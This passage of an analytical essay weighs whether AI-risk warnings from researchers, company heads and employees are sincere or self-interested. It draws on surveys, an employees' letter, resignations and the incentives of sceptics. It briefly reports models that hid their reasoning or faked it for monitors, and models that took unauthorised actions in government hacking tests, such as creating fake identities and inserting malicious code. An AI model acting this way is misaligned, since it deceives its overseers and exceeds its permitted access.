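Bengio co-founded the company Element AI in 2016 and sold it in 2020, before he began to warn of catastrophe. In 2025 he started LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI and relies on donors who worry about the risks. LawZero gives him an institutional reason to keep those donors worried, but he started it two years after he joined the public warnings.

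*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the chance of doom and cautions that they do not all refer to the same outcome. Hinton's is 10% to 20%, Bengio's is 20%, and Amodei's is 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts it below 0.01%. The three prizewinners understand the technology about equally well, but their estimates differ by a factor of at least a thousand, so anyone who cites Hinton as an authority has to explain why they don't give LeCun the same weight.

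### What AI researchers say

The most often quoted survey is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. They had all published in one of six leading conferences or journals. The main question was how likely advances in AI were to wipe out humanity, or to disempower it just as severely and permanently.

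The largest survey since then found much less concern about extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words.

The table adds three smaller surveys that Grace and colleagues summarise. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

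| Who answered | Date | Response rate | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | 15% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, or 10% when the question specified loss of control |
| 4,260 AI researchers (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 2024 | 4% | The one thing that worries you most | 3% named existential risk |
| 524 machine learning researchers | 2019 | 20% | Probability that human-level AI turns out extremely badly | Median 2% |
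| 327 computational linguists | 2022 | 5% | Is a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible this century? | 36% agreed |
| 88 superforecasters, and specialists including AI experts | 2022 | Not a mass mailing | Probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts |

The two large surveys are compatible. Someone who thinks there is a small chance of dying in a car crash may still say that the worst thing about driving is the traffic. In the 2024 survey, the most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Another 4% named alignment and control, which is closely related to existential risk. Adding the related categories of advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety brings that total to at most 12%. So most AI researchers probably thought extinction was possible, but few thought of it first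 when asked about their worries.

The wording of the extinction questions had an odd effect in the 2023 survey. One question asked about disaster by any route, and the median answer was 5%. Another asked only about disaster caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI. That can't be more likely than disaster by any route, yet the median was 10%. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the mismatch shows that the medians are rough measurements.

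Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who thought many of the survey's questions took a doomer's perspective. Some had respondents assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey never specified how human extinction would happen. Others objected that AI Impacts gets money from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that worries a great deal about AI.

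### The people who didn't answer

Dietterich read the survey's questions and declined to answer them, which also illustrates a problem with its sample. If sceptics are less likely to respond than worried people, the results will exaggerate the worry.

In the 2023 survey, 47% of those who got the main question gave a probability of at least 10%. Suppose, to take an extreme case, that such people were twice as likely as everyone else to respond. If their true share among researchers was *w*, then

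2*w* / (2*w* + 1 − *w*) = 0.47, so *w* = 31%.

Even if this bias were strong, almost a third of the field would still put the chance of an AI catastrophe higher than the chance of a crash that most people would accept when they fly.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives some evidence that the bias was smaller. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part to encourage more replies. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few quit when extinction came up.

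O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay people to take part. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers they analysed are about 4% of the 99,516 they invited. They admit that people interested in their questions may have been more likely to reply. That could have biased the answers in either direction.

A self-selected audience can give very different answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a talk at Harvard answered almost the same question that the researchers had answered in 2023. Their median answer before the talk was between 40% and 60%.

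The researchers' answers changed little between surveys, so if the companies were spreading alarm, it was not reaching these researchers. This is the most useful result for judging the companies' motives. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between the last two surveys, although ChatGPT had come out and the heads of three companies had signed the extinction statement in the meantime.

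Believing in the danger also didn't make researchers want a slowdown. When asked in 2023 what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one.

None of this shows what researchers thought in September 2026, because even the newer large survey predates agents that break into other companies' servers. The 2023 figures were still the standard comparison in November 2026, when Kauk put the main question to 241 language models for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Language models own no shares, but Kauk thinks their answers probably echo what people have written, including these surveys. Treating those answers as independent evidence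 would mostly count the same researchers again.

### The employees' letter

AI company employees have a financial stake, but they may lose money, their jobs or friends by giving a warning. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them said there was "a real risk" that AI would soon advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

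The people who agreed wanted very different things. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) quotes one OpenAI signatory who opposed stopping and hoped for a "pantheon" of superintelligences. Another, Leo Gao, called the situation a "deadly race". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many signatories, as saying they did not want a pause.

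Signing was cheap. Suppose an employee owned $5 million of shares, and the whole letter raised the chance of a slowdown by one percentage point. If a slowdown would cut the value of the shares by 20%, the employee's expected loss would be

0.01 × 0.20 × $5 million = $10,000,

and one signature accounts for only a tiny part of that. Amodei had signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so their employees were hardly defying the boss. But nearly a quarter of the names on a copy of the list made that evening were anonymous, which suggests that some people did expect to pay for it.

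By one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic attracts people who are already worried, so we would expect this difference even without any pressure to sign. We would also expect it if employees followed their chief executive. The letter is good evidence that employees well below the top of these companies were alarmed, but we can't reliably infer from it what share of them were.

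### Warnings that cost more

Daniel Kokotajlo took a much larger risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and he refused, expecting to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped its threat to take the shares after journalists found out, and he kept them. He couldn't have known that would happen when he refused, so his refusal is still strong evidence that he believed his own warnings.

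It is harder to tell how much money other departing researchers gave up. In February 2026, Axios described several AI experts quitting or going public with their fears, including an Anthropic researcher who left partly to write poetry. Coxon left in September. A researcher with years of experience at a leading company can usually find another good job, so resigning is a smaller financial sacrifice than it would be in most professions.

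Such fears predate 2026. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a report commissioned by the US government, whose co-author called the level of concern "difficult to overstate".

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be safely released. In tests, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

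Several of the sources said that their executives were out of touch with the dangers and might choose profit over safety, which a public relations department would not invent. A cynic could still read the warnings as publicity, since they appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Keeping the best models internal would also let a company use them for its own research while its rivals went without. The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are a tiny fraction of the roughly 16,000 who work at the two companies. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

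Insiders may be more frightened than outsiders because they have seen more. In *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, Michael Parekh (2026) writes that one Anthropic research run produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, while a customer with a $200 monthly subscription could get at most about 3 million in that time, from a weaker model.

Fortune (2026) quoted Marks, an Anthropic researcher, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference among AI researchers in general. If Marks is right, something about AI companies makes their senior people more worried. The cause could be what they have seen, the larger number of shares they own, or the longer time they have spent among colleagues who think the same way.

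People with no shares have confirmed some of what the insiders describe. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Britain's AISI, a government body, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during hacking tests. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. This supports the claim that the models are hard to control, but is far from showing that they could kill everyone.

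### Rewards other than money

People without a financial stake can have other motives. Messer (2026) argues in *The death of humanity* that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous, because "being dangerous makes them important". He says they predicted mass unemployment for ten years, then switched to predicting extinction in late 2023 when the unemployment didn't happen.

Messer's dates are wrong. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the end of humanity long before then, and the company heads signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Messer also co-founded an AI company. But his point about importance doesn't depend on the dates, because researchers who predict only modest improvements from AI don't get invited to brief presidents.

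The desire for status explains some warnings better than others. Hinton already had as much status as any living computer scientist before he warned about extinction. Yudkowsky had very little, and for years his opinions made most AI researchers think less of him. But those opinions also made him a central figure among readers of his website, and someone can care more about the approval of a few hundred friends than about a profession's contempt.

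Shared culture is a bigger difficulty, because many of the people who warn learned the argument from each other and so did not reach it independently. Bostrom built on Good's ideas and worked with Yudkowsky. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have often read both Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and many know one another socially.

Asking people outside that culture may not settle the matter, because they may not have thought about the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. The 2023 respondents who had hardly considered the subject gave a median of 5%. Yudkowsky's friends probably had no influence on that estimate, but it may not reflect much careful thought either. The people who know the arguments best tend to belong to the culture, partly because someone who finds the arguments silly has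 no reason to spend years studying them.

### The people who deny the danger

Jensen Huang has questioned the motives of people who warn governments about AI, asking "what is the purpose of that narrative and what are their intentions". Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* raises the same question about Huang, whose wealth had grown by nearly $100 billion during the AI boom. Because Nvidia profits from chip sales, his dismissal of these warnings is about as uninformative as a warning from someone who profits from alarm.

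Huang also complained that doomers were scaring people away from investing in AI. If he is right, the sales-pitch version is wrong that the warnings attract investors. In the same article, Gizmodo expresses "zero doubt" that AI companies use society-wide risks as marketing.

Venture capital firms have a similar interest. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI start-ups, which could struggle to pay for compliance with strict laws. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the firm helped launch a $100 million political fund and successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws. Johnston isn't neutral, because he founded the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI companies, but the investments and the fund are publicly known.

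Companies that release open-weight models would lose the most from a law against releasing dangerous weights, since they could no longer publish their best work. LeCun gave his low estimates of the risk while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, then the leading American developer of such models. In 2025 Nvidia accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Amodei called the claim that he wanted to control the industry an "outrageous lie". Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic was missing from the signatories of an open letter defending open-weight models, though Amodei said his company had never asked for a ban on them.

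LeCun's interests don't show that he is wrong, and the same goes for Bengio and LawZero's donors. LeCun has also argued for years that language models are a dead end, even while his employer was spending billions on them.

If we ignore everyone with an obvious stake, both the disagreement and much of the concern remain. Among those who doubt the warnings, Dietterich and van Erven don't sell chips, and superforecasters gave a much lower probability than AI experts did. But 77% of the 2024 respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and AI Impacts found a median of at least 5% in academia as well as in industry.

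In the 2024 survey, researchers at companies were more likely than the others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. A financial stake therefore seems to go with less alarm in most of the AI industry, as it does in most industries. The heads of the leading companies are exceptions, and their alarm came from the same books and arguments as everyone else's.

That makes it very unlikely that they invented the danger to help their businesses, but it doesn't explain why they talk about it so much. Soap makers didn't invent germs, but they had a good commercial reason to mention them in advertisements. A belief that has been around since 1965 also can't explain by itself why the companies waited until 2026 to ask for a slowdown.
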